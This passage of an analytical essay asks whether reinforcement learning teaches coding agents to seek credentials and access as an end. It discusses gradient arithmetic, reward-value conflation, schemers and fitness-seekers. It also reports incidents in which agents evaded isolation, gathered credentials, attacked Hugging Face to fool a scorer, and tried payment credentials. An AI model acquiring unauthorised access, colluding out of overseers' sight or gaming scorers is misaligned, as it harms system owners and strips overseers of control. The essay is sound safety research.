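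By the same reasoning, the effect of a reward that follows a credential request could depend on why the agent asked. If it asked because an error message said it lacked permission, training may strengthen the inference from the error to the request. If it asked because more access seemed good to have, training may strengthen that motive.

Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before the action, but in November 2022 he corrected this, saying it is not true in general. Reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

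Suppose that before deciding on a request, a network checks whether the familiar request form is available, whether access would help with this bug, and whether the action would give it more access. Each check has a weight, and the logit is the sum of the weights whose checks come out true. An episode changes each of those weights by R · (a − p), whatever its current size, so a weight of zero, which had no influence on the decision, rises as fast as a weight that caused it. Training can therefore strengthen a reason for acting that never influenced the agent's decisions.

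As in the earlier example, suppose access adds 10 percentage points to the success rate on 20% of bugs and nothing on the rest. The table gives the average effect credited to each weight while the request rate is still the same on every bug. Multiplying that effect by p(1 − p) gives the push on the weight.

| Training conditions | Familiar form (habit) | Access would help (means) | Gives more access (end) |
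|---|---|---|---|
| One form, useless requests are free | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| One form, useless requests cost 3 points | −0.004 | +0.02 | −0.004 |
| Ten forms, useless requests are free | +0.002 each | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Ten forms, useless requests cost 3 points | −0.0004 each | +0.02 | −0.004 |

If useless requests carry no penalty, the exact gradient strengthens a preference for access as much as it strengthens judgement about when access helps. With a penalty, it strengthens them by different amounts. Varying the form of the request weakens the habit of using any one form relative to both, because each form appears in only a tenth of the episodes. Training an agent on many different systems could therefore turn a narrow habit into a more general preference for access, unless some of those systems also penalise needless access.

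The example assumes the network already has a check for "more access", which a real network may lack. Turner's essay gives another reason for doubt. If the robot always puts rubbish away in a blue room, nobody expects it to end up seeking blue walls, even though they were present at every reward. Gaining access likewise accompanies success. A network is more likely to end up seeking access than blue walls, because agents already reason about permissions when they plan, but this makes step 6 possible rather than probable.

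Whether the agent comes to value access for its own sake also depends on how the credit survived. If requests for access spread only because they accompany thorough work that the agent has already chosen, training doesn't strengthen a preference for access. If the request comes first and earns credit for the thorough work that follows, some of that credit could reinforce choosing actions because they give more access.

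### Mistaking a means for an end in the reward

The most exact result on treating means as ends concerns the reward function rather than the agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts by distinguishing a state's reward from its value. Reward is how good it is to be in the state now, while value also counts the rewards expected later. Holding a key has no reward in itself but has a high value if a treasure chest is nearby.

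The example has three states. The agent begins in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for the intermediate state because that state leads to the goal. Under this faulty reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while a round trip earns 105/102, or about 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

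A much smaller mistake does the same damage. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β by mixing the true reward r with the value V:

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V

With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.02. The intermediate state has a value about 97 higher than the common state because the long wait is already over, and 2% of that outweighs the −1. The paper proves that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

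An environment is this sensitive when it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and high-value, low-reward states that it can visit as often as it likes. Coding work could meet both conditions, because fixing the bug ends the job but an agent can always ask for one more permission.

The mistake arises easily when a reward function is learned from human choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one in which the agent has just obtained production access, because a fix now seems likely. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, so it records the access itself as rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant, a complete conflation of reward and value. In an example they cite from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent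 trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

None of this applies directly to a policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and nothing for holding credentials, so an agent that gathered permissions forever would fail, and training would discourage it. PPO's second network estimates value, but PPO credits a step with the rise in that estimate, so the agent gets no credit for staying in the same state.

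The arithmetic does carry over to an agent that plans well and itself puts a little weight on access, wherever that weight came from. The weight might never change a decision that affects the tests on short tasks, so training wouldn't correct it. But it could determine what the agent does on a long task with a distant goal and plenty of access that is easy to get.

### Motives that training never uses

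Whether such a weight would last is a separate question. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the same question for other motives. It compares two kinds of agent that both do very well in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, such as having its behaviour carried over into the deployed model. A schemer wants some long-term outcome and pursues high scores only as a means to it.

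The post gives a reason to expect both fitness-seekers and schemers, and a reason to favour fitness-seekers. Both have one goal that applies everywhere, and training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more circumstances. But a schemer also needs a rule to stop chasing scores when this no longer serves its long-term goal. If that rule never affects anything during training, it may disappear. The schemer would then want to be selected as an end in itself rather than as a means.

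The same could happen to acquisition. Suppose credentials help on every training task, as keys did in Langosco and colleagues' training mazes. An agent that checks whether access would help always finds that it would, so the check never changes what the agent does. If the check disappears, the agent is left with a tendency to get access whether or not it helps.

The same considerations can also work against acquisition as an end. "Do whatever finishes the task" applies in every episode, including those where there is nothing to acquire, so it should get more reinforcement than "get access". If useless requests reduce reward, the agent must also keep judging whether access would help, and a willingness to give up success for access only loses reward. Redwood's argument therefore predicts that training will favour acquisition as an end when access nearly always helps or doesn't reduce reward,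 and as a means when the agent regularly meets access that isn't worth having.

An average gradient of zero leaves an unused computation unchanged, so the computation would fade only if something else acted on it, such as a penalty on large weights, sampling noise, or updates to other behaviour that used the same weights. Redwood Research suggests only that one might expect unused reasoning to atrophy, and says fitness-seekers themselves are far from certain to arise.

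The post also expects real agents to have mixed motives, and argues that a small long-term interest in power could matter a great deal. An agent may be able to undermine its developers while losing almost no reward, so its other motives would not stop it. Credentials that an agent can acquire without losing reward are a milder example, since even a slight preference for access would lead it to take them if it had no reason not to.

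### Agents that gained access beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, then gathered credentials and administrator rights on several systems.

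The incident is the closest known case to Turner's fifth step. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour, and that this may have contributed to the incident. It doesn't say whether the probing raised the success rate, so training could have correctly credited cheating that worked, or credited probing that accompanied success without causing it.

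Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Of all the behavior in the report, this looks most like acquisition as an end in itself. But the group was trying to fool the scoring system, and an open-ended project like that could also explain why agents gathered broadly useful access. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

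Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, and the access they gained had no effect on their scores. An observer who knew how the scoring worked would have seen them acquiring access they had no use for, but the agents thought they needed it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident and concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly because they wanted to understand the scorer. One leading agent assigned others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task, and seemed to lose interest when they found none, as an agent would if it wanted access as a means. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end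 their own runs, to gain information for the others. Those experiments are hard to reconcile with wanting access for oneself, although several of these agents believed that their own tasks were already lost.

These conclusions rest largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and often on other AI agents' summaries of it. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may have been too charitable. Their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and because they couldn't query the main model, they couldn't offer it useless credentials and see what it did.

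In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic, which was able to rerun the models, found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for the next stage of its attack. Anthropic blames the models' recklessness and biased reading of the evidence, and says that earlier system cards described milder cases, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials.

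To test the models' motives, Anthropic restarted them partway through the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 carried on when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. These edits changed what the models knew about permission and harm but not whether the access was useful, so the results can't distinguish a reckless pursuit of the task from a reckless pursuit of access. An edit showing that the exercise was already solved would better distinguish the two.

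Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise over training, and it could not identify a single root cause. OpenAI, by contrast, saw out-of-bounds probing increase. These results don't conflict, because the companies measured different behaviours in different models. Neither company reports whether needless acquisition became more common during training.

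None of the reports here can establish whether agents acquire credentials out of habit, as a means or as an end, although the stated reasons and the abandoned lines of attack best fit acquisition as a means. Better records would help only partly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools. These would show what an agent had seen when it took a credential, but not whether it would have taken it if it had known the credential was useless.
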